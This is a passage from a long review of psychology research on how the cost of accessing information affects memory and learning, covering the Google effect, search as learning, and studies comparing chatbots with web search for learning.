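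The Michigan web searchers could have made up for learning less from each search by doing more searches, but these students remembered too little of each pattern to catch up by copying more. In the time it took to copy one pattern with the delay, a student who could always see the target could copy 2.4 patterns. Even if she remembered 0.6 blocks from each and forgot none of them, she would remember only 1.4 blocks, compared with 4.5 for a student with the delay.

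Better memory helped students resume after an interruption. Morgan and colleagues stopped some students partway through a pattern and gave them ten seconds of sums. When interruptions came on half of the patterns, students who had to wait to see the target resumed without looking at it 53% of the time, compared with 2% for those who only had to move the mouse. When interruptions came on 25 of the 30 patterns, the rate for students who had to wait fell to 26%. Morgan and colleagues think students put less effort into memorising when interruptions kept making them forget.

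### Solving puzzles from memory

Copying requires no planning, so researchers also tried puzzles. Waldron, Patrick and colleagues (2006), in *Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind*, asked 72 students to rearrange ten coloured blocks into a target pattern by sliding one block at a time into an empty space next to it. When the patterns were always visible, students needed 38.0 moves on average. They needed 40.2 when they had to move the mouse to see a pattern, and 42.4 when they also had to wait 2.5 seconds for the target. With the delay, they looked at the target five times per puzzle instead of 49, and made almost nine moves between looks. Working from memory apparently made planning harder.

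The same researchers also had some students type a command such as "move_left" to move a block, while others pressed an arrow key. Those who typed needed fewer moves (35.8 instead of 44.6) and looked at the target more often. So extra effort made people think ahead when it applied to moving the blocks, but not when it applied to viewing the target.

A later study, *The influence of goal-state access cost on planning during problem solving* (Waldron, Patrick and Duggan, 2011), tested 36 students in each of two experiments. Students with a delay planned more before moving and less while moving, but they did not need more or fewer moves than the others. The screen layout may explain why the delay did no harm this time. In 2006, students with covered windows could not see their own blocks and the target together, whereas in 2011 students' own blocks stayed visible, so after uncovering the target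 they could compare the two and work out several moves before leaving it.

Morgan and Patrick, in *Paying the price works*, then found a clear benefit from delaying access to information. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs of different sizes between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each puzzle had four discs and took at least 15 moves. Students who had to wait 2.5 seconds to see the target needed 18.2 moves, compared with 21.7 for those who only had to move the mouse and 22.7 for those who could always see it. The students who had to wait solved half of the puzzles in the minimum number of moves, compared with 22% for the mouse group and 13% for the group that could always see the target. They took no longer overall, and they were the only group whose share of perfect solutions rose with practice.

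This is the best evidence in these experiments that a small obstacle can help people learn a method as well as remember a picture. The results probably differ because people had to hold different amounts in mind. Four discs are easier to remember than ten blocks on a grid of sixteen squares, so the students working with discs had attention left for working out a strategy.

### Habits that outlast the delay

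People don't adjust completely when access becomes easier. In *The influence of training and experience on memory strategy* (Patrick, Morgan and colleagues, 2015), some students trained on the block task with a 2.5-second delay and others without one, and then everyone copied patterns with no delay. According to *The transcendental mind*, the Psychonomic Society's summary of the research, the delay group placed 3.45 blocks correctly after their first look during training, compared with 2.15 for the others. Once the delay was gone, the delay group still placed 2.86, compared with 2.14.

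The students relied less on memory when access became easier, but a little more than half of the difference remained. This could mean that someone who learned to do research in a library keeps taking more care to remember what she reads, at least for a while, though ten patterns in a laboratory are limited evidence about habits over a career. The habit also formed very quickly. In another experiment by Patrick and colleagues, two consecutive delays within a single pattern were enough to make people memorise more.

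Using a search engine can also become a habit. Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin asked people to answer difficult trivia questions, either with Google or from memory. They then gave everyone easier questions and let them choose whether to use Google. Those who had used it for the difficult questions were more likely to use it for the easy ones, and about 30% of them did not try to answer a single easy question from memory (*Using the Internet to access information inflates future use of the Internet to access other information*, published in *Memory*). This result concerns what people chose to do and doesn't show that they had become less able to remember the answers.

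### The Google effect

The best-known study of search engines and memory is *Google effects on memory* (2011), by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. Wegner had earlier developed the idea of transactive memory, in which people rely on others to remember things for them and need only remember whom to ask. The researchers suggested that people had come to rely on the internet in the same way, and they tested the idea in four experiments.

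In Sparrow and colleagues' first experiment, participants answered easy or difficult trivia questions and then named the colours in which words appeared on a screen. People are slower to name the colour of a word when its meaning is already on their minds. After difficult questions, participants took longer with computer-related words, such as "Google", than with other words. The researchers concluded that people think of computers when they don't know an answer.

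In the second experiment, participants typed trivia statements into a computer, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain" (Harvard Magazine, *Daniel Wegner finds that access to information online changes memory function*). Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected erasure recalled roughly 30% of the statements, compared with roughly 20% for the others. Explicitly asking people to remember the statements made little difference.

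In the third experiment, participants were told that the computer had saved some statements, saved others in a particular folder, and erased the rest. They were best at recognising the statements they thought had been erased.

In the fourth, the computer told participants which folder held each statement. They remembered the folder for about half of the statements, but could recall only about a quarter of the statements. The comparison favours the folders, because the researchers gave a hint when asking about them (for instance, which folder held the statement about the ostrich), while participants had to recall the statements unaided. There were also only a few folders, so participants would have guessed some correctly.

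In the block task, researchers varied how long it took to look at information again, whereas in their second and third experiments, Sparrow and colleagues varied whether people expected to be able to look at it again at all. A statement on the web that takes a minute to find is somewhere in between, so we can't use the size of the difference between "saved" and "erased" to estimate how much people would forget if a search became a few seconds faster.

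The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that the memory experiments did not involve the internet. People might have forgotten just as much if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend. The effect would then be an ordinary result of having a record, but it would still matter for the web, which holds far more than any notebook could.

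### Attempts to repeat it

In 2018, Colin Camerer, Anna Dreber and colleagues reported their attempts to repeat one experiment from each of 21 social science papers published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015. On average, they used about five times as many participants as the original researchers. They reproduced the original finding in 13 of the 21 experiments, but not in the Google experiment. Guido Hesselmann tried the Google experiment again in 2020 and also found no conclusive evidence for the effect.

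Both attempts used the first experiment, on naming colours. They cast serious doubt on the idea that hard questions automatically make people think of Google, but they did not test whether people forget what a computer has saved. The evidence for that claim comes from the other three experiments.

Schooler and Storm's 2021 paper, *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information, if the saving process is perceived as reliable*, states its main result in its title. When participants had no particular reason to trust the computer, their memory for saved statements was not clearly worse than for deleted ones. This fits the idea that people let go of information because they are relying on the record, but it also means that just telling someone a file is saved may not affect what they remember.

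People remember less partly because they make less effort. In two other experiments, participants studied lists for as long as they liked. Some expected to have the list during the test, but nobody was given it. This expectation changed how they studied and for how long, which partly explained why they recalled less. But much of the difference remained after the researchers accounted for effort, so something else must contribute too.

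Gong and Yang's 2024 meta-analysis, *Google effects on memory: a meta-analytical review of the media effects of intensive Internet search behavior*, supported the existence of a Google effect. The effect was stronger among people who used phones than among people who used computers, and weaker among people who already knew more about the subject. But Gong and Yang used the term broadly, and their outcomes included mental load, how highly people rate their own memory and thinking, and habits of internet use. Combining such different outcomes doesn't turn them into one measure, so the meta-analysis supports a family of related effects better than it supports any particular loss of recall.

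### What people gain by saving

Not having to remember some information can make it easier to learn something else. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), Storm and Stone had participants study a list of words in one computer file and then a second list in another. Participants sometimes saved the first file before opening the second and sometimes closed it without saving. They remembered more of the second list when they had saved the first file.

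The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable or when the first list was too short to interfere with the second. Both results fit the explanation that people stop keeping the first list in mind once they trust the computer to store it. Runge, Frings and Tempel later found that saving a list also improved people's performance on a different kind of demanding task.

A student could benefit in the same way if she bookmarks one article and then gives the next her full attention. But this helps only if she has something else worth learning. Participants in Storm and Stone's experiment always had a second list to study, whereas a student may save an article and then stop reading.

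### Harm, reallocation or no effect

The evidence could mean that easy access harms memory, that it changes what people use their memory for, or that it has little effect.

People with easy access often remember less of the particular information they used, and in the Tower of Hanoi experiment they also failed to improve with practice. Storm and his colleagues found that search can become a habit, so people may get less practice at recalling things and end up knowing less. But these studies don't show that easy access damages the ability to remember. Morgan and colleagues randomly assigned similar students to each group, and those who had to wait to see the target remembered far more within the same session. The students who could always see it could presumably have remembered as much, but had no reason to.

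The strongest evidence is for a change in how people use their memory. People memorise more as soon as doing so saves them time, learn new material better after saving the old, and forget saved information mainly when they trust the record. Their memory for which folder holds the information also supports this, but less strongly because they were given hints.

The case for little or no effect is strong for the colour-naming experiment, which failed to replicate twice. It is weaker for recall of saved information, which depends on conditions that a researcher can easily fail to create. It doesn't apply to the block experiments, since several of them found the same pattern. But these experiments come largely from two connected research groups, and most of the participants were psychology students or other undergraduates.

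### Why remembering blocks is not deep learning

The block experiments support a narrow version of the argument's third step, that people who search in an easy, shallow way learn less. The pattern of blocks is random, so a student who remembers all ten has nothing to explain, apply or evaluate. She has reached only the first level of Bloom's scale, remembering, and the researchers tested even that within moments of her finishing the pattern. The ostrich statement is only slightly better as a test of learning, because a person can recall it perfectly without knowing anything about how eyes or brains work.

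Remembering helps understanding, since a reader who has forgotten the start of an explanation can't follow the end, but the effort of remembering can also get in the way. The students in the block-sliding task did worst when they had to remember the target, and a delay did no harm to those who could see their blocks and the target together while they planned. Someone working out which of two accounts of lightning is wrong may likewise do better with both pages open than with one memorised.

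## What people learn from web search, and what they think they learned

To test the third step of the argument, researchers need to have people search the web for something they must understand, then question them about it. Five experiments in *Information without knowledge* (Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, 2021) came close to this. Some participants searched online for a text and studied it for a quiz, while others received the same information without searching. The searchers scored lower on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material, and in some experiments more confident.

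### Finding a text and being given it

In one task, described in KQED's *Recent studies on the "Google effect"*, participants had to search for a page about autism treatments on apa.org and read it. They knew that the quiz would cover that page, and they pasted its address into the experiment to prove they had found it. So worse sources don't explain the searchers' lower scores. The clutter of a web page can't fully explain them either, because Fisher and colleagues also compared searchers with people who clicked on a link to the same page, and the searchers still scored lower.

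SMU Cox's *Internet Learning* (2019), an account of an earlier version of the research, reports that searching reduced study time in two experiments. Fisher and colleagues concluded that this did not explain the searchers' lower scores. They think that searching shows people how easily they could find the text again, so they store less of it. This would be the Google effect, produced by a real search. Storing less was a mistake here, because participants knew they could not look anything up during the quiz.

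These results support the original claim less well than they seem to. People who searched for the text learned less than people who were given it on their screens, even though searching took more work. If easy access were harmful in itself, the people given the text should have learned the least. Fisher and colleagues also had no group that looked for the text in a library, so we can't tell whether web searchers learn less than library users did.

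The task also left out most of what worries critics of web search. Participants looked for one named page and read it, so they had no chance to jump between sources or settle for a bad one. The experiments test whether searching itself harms learning, but not whether shallow or indiscriminate searching does. According to KQED, the British educator Peps McCrea concluded from them that teachers should usually "just teach it" and not tell students to "just Google it". That is sensible if students need to remember a set text, but students who are always given the right page get no practice at finding or judging one.

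### Why searchers feel that they know more

In nine experiments published in 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had some people search online for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as American history. The searchers rated themselves higher than the others did, but new knowledge can't justify the difference because their searches hadn't covered those subjects.

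Fisher, Goddu and Keil ruled out several simple causes of the effect. People who read the same explanations without searching rated themselves lower than searchers did, so the effect did not come from having the answers. People given a direct link to the page did not show it, but people who searched did, even when the researchers filtered the results so that they contained nothing useful. To check whether searchers were rating what they could look up rather than what they knew, the researchers showed people brain images with different amounts of activity and asked which would look most like their own brain as they answered such questions. Searchers chose the more active brains.

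*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) found similar overconfidence in eight experiments with 1,917 people. Participants who used Google on a quiz became more confident in their own memory as well as in their ability to find information. *The Psychologist* reports that they also expected to do better than other people on a second quiz without outside help, but they did no better. This is clearer evidence of a mistake than a high self-rating, because the prediction can be compared with an actual score.

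Google users might feel clever simply because they answered so many questions correctly. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes how Ward examined this by falsely telling some participants that they had got eight of ten questions right, then asking whether they agreed. Google users were as confident in their memory as the people who believed the false score, while people who had answered without Google were only as confident as those who didn't believe it. Google users seem to have taken credit for a score that came partly from using Google. The comparison is not fully random, though, because people who readily believed the false score may have been more confident to begin with.

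Speed probably contributes to the illusion. In an older study by Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz, people expected to remember best the answers that came to mind fastest, but they remembered those answers worse. *Search fluency as a misleading measure of memory* (Stone and Storm, 2021) found that people also expect to remember answers better when they find them quickly online. *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding* (Hamilton and Qi) reports that people become more confident in their own knowledge when a search engine makes information easier to find. If people treat a fast search as a sign of knowledge, a faster tool could make them more overconfident even if they learn as much as before.

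Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the main finding in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things higher than people who only read the same explanations. Pictures on the web pages did not account for the difference. Another possible cause is that the list of search results previews the content, so the page already seems familiar when searchers open it. Eliseev's dissertation, *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, extended the work to looking up translations and solving word-search puzzles. She concluded that how searching affects confidence depends on which cues people see as they search. If so, a different layout might reduce the overconfidence without slowing the search.

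### When the illusion weakens

Some researchers have found only part of the illusion, or none of it. In *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, Bittner and Storm (2021) confirmed that people who search once are more likely to search again, but found no conclusive evidence that searching changed how much people thought they knew.

In *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments*, Flanagin and Lew (2022) had 178 people answer 15 trivia questions in one of three ways. One group searched immediately, another had to think about each question for six seconds before searching, and the third wrote down answers to all the questions before looking anything up. The people who paused were about as confident as those who searched immediately, though even a short pause might reduce overconfidence if the ease of searching causes it. Those who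 wrote down their answers first rated their thinking ability lower and expected a lower score on another quiz without a search engine, but they did not rate their memory significantly lower.

Ward also found that people became less confident when they had to write down their answers before using Google. People who only think about a question can see the answer online and feel that they knew it all along, which is harder to do after writing down a wrong answer or leaving a blank. Higher confidence isn't always a mistake, though. In Flanagin and Lew's third study, the most competent people tended to underestimate their performance, and access to web-based information removed that tendency.

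*Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making* (2008) reports an experiment in which people answered health questions, searched the web, and answered again. Both accuracy and confidence rose after the search. Among 905 answers from people who had given a definite answer at first, 636 were right before searching and 750 were right afterwards, with 161 changing from wrong to right and 47 from right to wrong. People were confident in 55% of wrong answers before searching and 82% afterwards. For right answers, the share rose from 62% to 96%.

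But fewer answers were wrong after the search. If those percentages apply to all 905 answers, about 28% of the confident answers were wrong before the search and about 15% were wrong after it. This rough estimate suggests that confident answers became more trustworthy overall. The people who were still wrong would have been harder to correct, because most of them now felt sure.

### What researchers on "search as learning" find

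Research on what people learn from web searches has grown into a field called search as learning. Researchers record people's queries and clicks, and assess what they have learned with quizzes, essays or self-reports.

People often learn from searching, but how much they learn depends on what they already know. In the two experiments in *Consulting Dr. Google* (2026), a web search improved people's knowledge of social phobia, but not of depression or anorexia nervosa, which are better known. It did not make them feel better prepared to make a health decision about any of the three conditions.

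*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings about who learns most. People who put more effort into browsing web pages and can write more complex queries tend to learn more, as do people who use more technical terms. This seems to support the third step, since people who make less effort learn less, but other differences between people could produce the same pattern.

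Someone who searches for "charge separation in storm clouds" instead of "lightning" already knows something about the subject, which will help her understand what she reads. Interest can have a similar effect, because it makes people search more thoroughly and pay closer attention. Von Hoyer and colleagues warn that researchers can't observe motivation directly, although it influences both searching and learning. Complex tasks lead people to enter more queries, and may also offer more to learn.

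Suppose that interested pupils read for 40 minutes and gain eight points on a test, while bored pupils read for ten minutes and gain two. The extra half hour may not explain the six-point difference. If the interested pupils gained seven of their points in the first ten minutes, the extra half hour gave them only one, and making the bored pupils read for longer might help them just as little. Such comparisons can also make reading time look less useful than it is, because some people stay on a page for a long time when they are confused.

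Reading must cause some of the learning, since nobody learns from a page they never read. But researchers can't tell how much more people learn by reading longer or searching more carefully unless they randomly assign some people to do so.

### Difficulties that help and difficulties that only take time

The psychologist Robert Bjork's idea of "desirable difficulties" is a well-known reason to think that effort can cause learning. These are conditions that make learning harder at the time but help people remember and use what they learned later. For example, people usually remember a text better if they test themselves on it than if they reread it.

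Even a failed attempt to answer a question can help people remember the correct answer. Giebl's (2023) dissertation, *How to Make the Internet a More Effective Learning Tool*, describes an experiment by Nate Kornell and colleagues with 60 loosely related word pairs, such as "whale" and "mammal". Participants saw half of the pairs complete for 13 seconds. For the rest, they saw the first word for eight seconds while they tried to guess the second, then saw the full pair for five. They later remembered more of the pairs they had tried to guess, although most of their guesses were wrong and they had seen the full pairs for less than half as long.

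Guessing makes the learner think about whales and what might go with them. Walking to a library shelf or scrolling through results for the right website also takes effort, but people can do either without thinking about the subject. Making information harder to reach is therefore desirable only if it makes people work on the material itself. In the block-copying experiments, the delay helped because it gave students a reason to memorise the pattern. The searchers in Fisher and colleagues' study had no similar reason to memorise the page, so it isn't surprising that the extra work of finding it didn't help them.

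### Trying before searching

Giebl and her colleagues tested whether thinking about a problem before searching helps people learn. They taught 240 students some basic programming, then set them a problem that also required ideas they had not learned. One group had to work on the problem for at least four minutes before searching, then had six minutes to read the page they found. The other group could search almost immediately and had ten minutes to read. A simulated search engine took everyone to the same page, so neither group could find a better source.

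Although nobody solved the problem before searching, the students who had tried scored 56% on the final test, compared with 50% for the others. Each question offered three answers, so guessing would give 33%, and the two groups scored 23 and 17 points above that. The test asked students to choose code for new tasks, so it measured whether they could both recall the ideas and apply them.

Students with some programming experience seemed to benefit more from trying first. They scored 64% if they did and 55% if they didn't, while beginners scored 48% and 46%. The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant, though it would make sense if people need some knowledge to make a useful attempt.

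Giebl and her colleagues then ran four experiments with easy and hard trivia questions. A typical hard question asked for the name of the unit for six feet of water (a fathom). Each student answered some questions using each method the experiment compared, played Tetris for ten minutes, and then tried to recall the answers. The table shows the results for hard questions.

| Hard answers recalled | Experiment 1 (62 students) | Experiment 2a (67) | Experiment 2b (44) | Experiment 3 (223) |
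|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to answer, then used Google | 44% | 47% | 44% | 59% |
| Used Google immediately | 35% | 39% | 36% | 52% |
| Saw the answer without searching | – | 38% | 38% | 46% |
| Tried to answer, then saw it | – | – | – | 50% |

Trying to answer a question before searching raised students' recall by seven to nine points in every experiment, although they had to spend only five seconds on the attempt. They did the same search whether or not they tried first, so the benefit came from thinking about the question and not from the effort of finding the answer. For easy questions, trying first made no clear difference in the first three experiments, probably because the answers came to mind anyway.

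The researchers excluded between a fifth and a third of participants in each experiment for technical problems or for not following the instructions. This probably did not distort the comparison much, since each student used every method, but the results describe only people who followed the instructions.

Searching by itself had a smaller and less consistent effect. In two experiments, students remembered about as many hard answers when they used Google immediately as when they were shown the answers. In the third, they remembered six points more when they used Google immediately. Stone, James and Storm (2020), in *Searching the Internet Potentiates the Learning of Searched Information*, also found signs that searching can help people learn what they search for. This seems to contradict Fisher and colleagues' finding that searchers learned less than people who received the text directly.

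The tasks may explain the difference. Giebl's students typed each question into Google and copied out the answer, so searching made them work with the exact fact they would be tested on. Fisher's searchers needed only a topic and the name of a website to find their page, and the quiz covered details they had not yet read. Time may also have played a part, since Giebl's students had up to 90 seconds for each search but saw the answers for only six or ten seconds when they didn't search. Both explanations are guesses, but they fit the idea that effort helps only when it goes into the material.

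People can attempt an answer first and still use fast search. Storm, James and Stone (2021) also found that a first attempt can help people who then go online, in *Pretesting can be beneficial even when using the internet to answer questions*. But few people seem to try first. In the two experiments where Giebl asked, about four in five students said they usually look up an answer immediately, even though more than half thought that trying first and then searching would help them remember it best. She later gave students the first letters of the answer as a hint, and found that hints may make people more willing to try without reducing the benefit.

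## Learning from a chatbot compared with web search

If effort spent on the material itself helps people learn, chatbot users should learn less than web searchers, even from the same facts, because the chatbot judges and combines much of the information for them. Several research teams have tested this by randomly assigning people to one tool or the other. Their results disagree, partly because the teams measured quite different things.

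### Writing advice for a friend

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, seven with 10,462 participants in total. In most of them, people learned about a topic with either a chatbot or a search engine and then wrote advice for a friend. In the first, 1,104 people advised a friend who wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They could use Google or ChatGPT for as long as they liked before they started writing.

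According to Hedrih's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (2026), chatbot users spent less time learning than web searchers and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into the advice they wrote, and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and varied less from person to person. In a further experiment, 1,501 people who didn't know which tool the writers had used rated the chatbot users' advice as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it (infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025)).

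In the second experiment, 1,979 people each typed a single query and then saw the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. Those who read the summary wrote shallower advice. So even if ChatGPT showed people less varied information than Google did, that can't fully explain why chatbot users wrote generic advice. Neither group had to do much to find the information, so the difference probably came from opening separate pages and combining their contents.

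Another experiment kept everyone on the same company's product by comparing ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above the links. The result matched that of the earlier experiment. This matters because people can get an AI answer without deciding to use a chatbot.

Melumad and Yun also gave people a version of ChatGPT that supplied web links with its answers, but these people still wrote shallower advice than those who used standard Google. In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025), Melumad explains that people who had already received a summary weren't motivated to look at the original sources. About 800 people took part, and only about one in four clicked on any link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*. Because so few people opened the links, the experiment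 doesn't show whether reading them would help. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer, who commented on the research for Science News Explores, thinks that following the links or checking the facts would give chatbot users some of the benefits of web search.

### How much advice reveals about knowledge

None of these results comes from a test of knowledge. Suppose two people know the same ten facts about growing tomatoes. One enjoys explaining them and writes down eight, while the other wants to finish and writes down four. The second person's advice would look shallower, although she knows just as much. Chatbot users put less effort into their writing, which could explain some of the difference.

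Participants' own reports of how much they learned don't settle the question either. Ward and others found that people tend to overrate their knowledge after searching the web, which may partly explain why Google users felt they learned more. The ratings by other people avoid this problem, but the raters judged the advice, not what its writer knew.

Hedrih points out that participants were paid the same however good their advice was. Someone who only wants to finish can paraphrase a summary in a minute, but with a list of links she has to open at least one page. Low stakes could therefore make the difference larger than it would be for a student facing an exam. Later experiments used topics that mattered more to the participants and gave similar results, but people can care about a topic and still have nothing to lose by learning it badly.

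*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment. Participants used either ChatGPT or Google to research nanoparticles in sunscreen, a scientific question on which the evidence is unsettled, and then wrote a recommendation. Those who used ChatGPT reported less mental effort but gave weaker reasons and arguments, according to a summary in *Learning and Engaging With AI* (Marois, Lavallée and colleagues, 2026). Stadler and colleagues suggested that the web's more varied and difficult sources had made people think harder.

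Making a recommendation is closer to critical learning than giving gardening advice is, because a good recommendation has to weigh conflicting claims. The result is also harder to explain by length alone, because the researchers judged the quality of the argument. But people who put less effort into writing may also argue less well, so the result has some of the same weakness.

### Eight days of learning about nutrition

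The nutrition study by Mittal and colleagues included a knowledge test. They assigned 40 people to ChatGPT and 40 to Google. Each day, participants used their tool for at least ten minutes to learn about a topic such as healthy eating while travelling, and were then asked to spend at least 20 minutes on their diary. Google users added "-ai" to every query to hide the AI Overview.

On the final test, Google users scored an average of 12.86 out of 17 and ChatGPT users 11.62, although the ChatGPT users had done slightly better on three questions at the start. Mittal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.069, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tools were equally good. This matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction; the more usual two-sided test would give about 0.14. A rough calculation from their figures suggests the true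 difference could be anywhere from 0.4 points in ChatGPT's favour to almost 3 points in Google's.

Only 14 of the 40 ChatGPT users and 21 of the 40 Google users completed the study. Some of the others found the diary too much work, and the researchers removed people who kept submitting poor entries. The remaining groups may therefore not have been comparable. The test would understate the harm if people who disliked ChatGPT left, since those who stayed may have been unusually good at using it, but would overstate the harm if busy but capable people left.

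ChatGPT and Google users differed most clearly on two multiple-choice questions about applying and evaluating information. On the first, which involved interpreting a nutrition label, 64% of ChatGPT users and 62% of Google users answered correctly before the study. Afterwards, 57% of ChatGPT users and 95% of Google users did. On the second, which involved comparing animal and plant sources of protein, 21% of ChatGPT users and 57% of Google users answered correctly.

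Mittal and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They compared the tools separately on each of nine multiple-choice questions, so even if the tools were equally good, there was up to about a one in three chance that at least one question would appear to show a real difference. The label result is stronger than the protein result because the Google users improved so much on the same question.

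The diaries suggest that the gap had as much to do with what ChatGPT showed people as with how hard they worked. Several users complained that it gave them no real nutrition labels to practise on, and one read the labels on packets at home instead. Another noticed that its advice was written as if everyone ate meat. A newer chatbot might do better on both points, or users could ask for what was missing, but a beginner may not know what to ask for.

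The diary entries also differed in how people looked for information.

| Share of diary entries that mention this | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow or personal question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsing without a specific question | 9% | 44% |
| Choosing information by its credibility | 0% | 31% |
| Returning regularly to a particular source | 0% | 19% |
| Checking information against another source | 3% | 19% |
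| Taking away general principles | 66% | 97% |
| Taking away a finished product, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |
| Ending dissatisfied | 12% | 11% |

ChatGPT users often began with their own height, weight or diet, while Google users asked how much protein, fat and carbohydrate people need in general. Personal questions are sensible for planning a meal, but they give users less chance to come across things they didn't know to ask about. ChatGPT users also browsed much less often.

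One participant asked ChatGPT how much of each nutrient a balanced meal should contain. ChatGPT produced a meal plan and offered a shopping list. A Google user with a similar question found a dietitian's blog that explained the recommended proportions, which she could apply to any meal. The ChatGPT user wrote that she would keep using it to plan her meals, so for her it may have replaced the skill the course was meant to teach.

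These contrasts are consistent with the test results, but Mittal and colleagues don't claim to show which habits led to which scores.

### Arguments about school uniforms and bottled water

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen expected chatbot users to do worse on debated topics, and published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They had 194 people research one of four claims, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms or that bottled water should be banned. About half used a search engine the researchers had built, and the rest used a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. Participants listed arguments for and against the claim before and after their research, and then explained their own opinion.

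Chatbot users came up with 2.77 new arguments on average and search users with 2.58. Chatbot users scored 2.82 and search users 2.85 on a four-point scale of reasoning, which covered how coherent an explanation was and whether it considered more than one perspective. Neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment was large enough that, by a rough calculation, using a chatbot instead of search is unlikely to reduce the average number of new arguments by more than about 0.4 or the average reasoning score by more than about 0.3 points.

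But the number of new arguments may not be a sensitive measure of learning. Most adults have heard the main arguments about school uniforms, and people probably remembered some of the ones they added afterwards rather than learning them. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen had no group that listed arguments twice without using a tool, so we can't tell how many of the two or three new arguments people had learned. If they learned only one, even a large effect on learning would have changed the total very little.

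The researchers also changed this measure after publishing their plan. They had planned to subtract the number of arguments people gave before their research from the number they gave afterwards, but most people didn't repeat their earlier arguments, so the researchers counted only the new ones. The change was reasonable, but it gave them a choice that publishing a plan is supposed to remove. The reasoning score didn't have this problem and showed no difference either.

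Chatbot users in this experiment spent 479 seconds on their research, almost 50% longer than the 329 seconds search users spent, and their outcomes were about the same. They may have been more absorbed, or they may just have had long answers to read.

### Essays about the internet and the power grid

In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) chose two topics that students were less likely to know well, how the internet works and how the power grid works. Each of 20 students wrote an essay on one topic, spent up to ten minutes learning about it with ChatGPT or Google, and wrote the essay again. They then did the same for the other topic with the other tool. Two schoolteachers graded every essay without knowing which tool the student had used.

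The essays improved after both tools, with no clear difference in total grades between them. Accuracy was the only one of seven criteria that differed significantly, with teachers rating the ChatGPT essays 4.08 on a five-point scale and the Google essays 3.60. Because seven criteria were tested, this difference could easily be due to chance. Still, it does not support the idea that chatbot users pick up more false information, at least on subjects as well documented as these.

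Comparing each student with themselves controls for differences in ability, which helps in a small study. But with only 20 students, the study could still have missed a moderate difference. Students could also consult their notes while writing, so the essays show what they could explain with help rather than what they remembered.

The students wrote longer and more varied messages to ChatGPT, at about ten words each, compared with five for Google. They asked for simpler explanations and for more on points they had not understood. Divekar and colleagues suggest that students using ChatGPT put less effort into combining sources and more into working out what they didn't know and putting it into words. That would also be work on the material, and might make up for some of what students lose by using a chatbot. The study did not test this, and some of the messages only told ChatGPT to turn its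 answers into an essay.

A plagiarism checker matched 13% of the text in the average Google essay to existing sources, compared with 2% for ChatGPT. The lower figure probably doesn't mean that the ChatGPT essays were more the students' own work, because the checker can match text copied from published pages but not new sentences written by a chatbot. It's therefore difficult to tell from an essay alone how much of the work of combining information the student did.

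### A surprise memory test

Marois and colleagues tested how well people remembered what they had looked up. Participants in Quebec wrote short answers to 12 questions, such as what the main environmental threats to sea turtles are. One group used the web without AI. The other used a chatbot and could check its answers on the web. About half an hour after the last question, everyone took an unexpected test without help, with one question on each subject. For example, they had to name a human activity that harms turtles.

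Web searchers got 51% of the memory questions right and chatbot users 43%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the analysis included only 56 people, so this is weak evidence that the tools are equal. Marois and colleagues calculated that their results were about two and a half times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, which is very weak evidence by the usual standards. By a rough estimate, the data are also consistent with chatbot use lowering scores by up to 18 percentage points.

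Chatbot users rated their effort at 2.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for web searchers, and consulted 0.6 websites per question, compared with 1.5. But the two groups pasted in answers unchanged at similar rates, 58% for chatbot users and 49% for web searchers. Web searchers also avoided much of the work of combining information, which may be one reason they did not remember clearly more than chatbot users did. In both groups, people who pasted more answers remembered less.

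Of the 27 chatbot users, the 17 who checked at least one answer on the web got 51% of the memory questions right, the same as the web searchers. The ten who never checked got 30%. Checking may have helped people learn, but the participants chose whether to check, and those who did may have been more interested or more careful throughout. Marois and colleagues recommend an experiment in which some chatbot users have to check, which would separate the two explanations.

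The chatbot in this experiment was Phi-3, a small model from 2024. Users who noticed its mistakes had more reason to look things up than they would have had with a better model. So being able to check may have protected these participants more than it would protect people whose chatbot is nearly always right.

Marois and colleagues also describe a reading experiment by Ju (2023), in which people who had an AI summarize an article recalled 25% less of it than people who wrote their own summary. Those who received guidance from a chatbot while reading recalled 12% less. The experiment did not include web search, but it suggests that combining the information oneself matters.

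### Brain activity during essay writing

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Beresnitzky and colleagues, 2025), the study that attracted the most public attention, recorded people's electrical brain activity while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. The ChatGPT group had weaker connectivity than the other groups (activity in different parts of their brains was less closely linked). They also had more trouble quoting from the essays they had just written. The study did not directly test learning about a topic.

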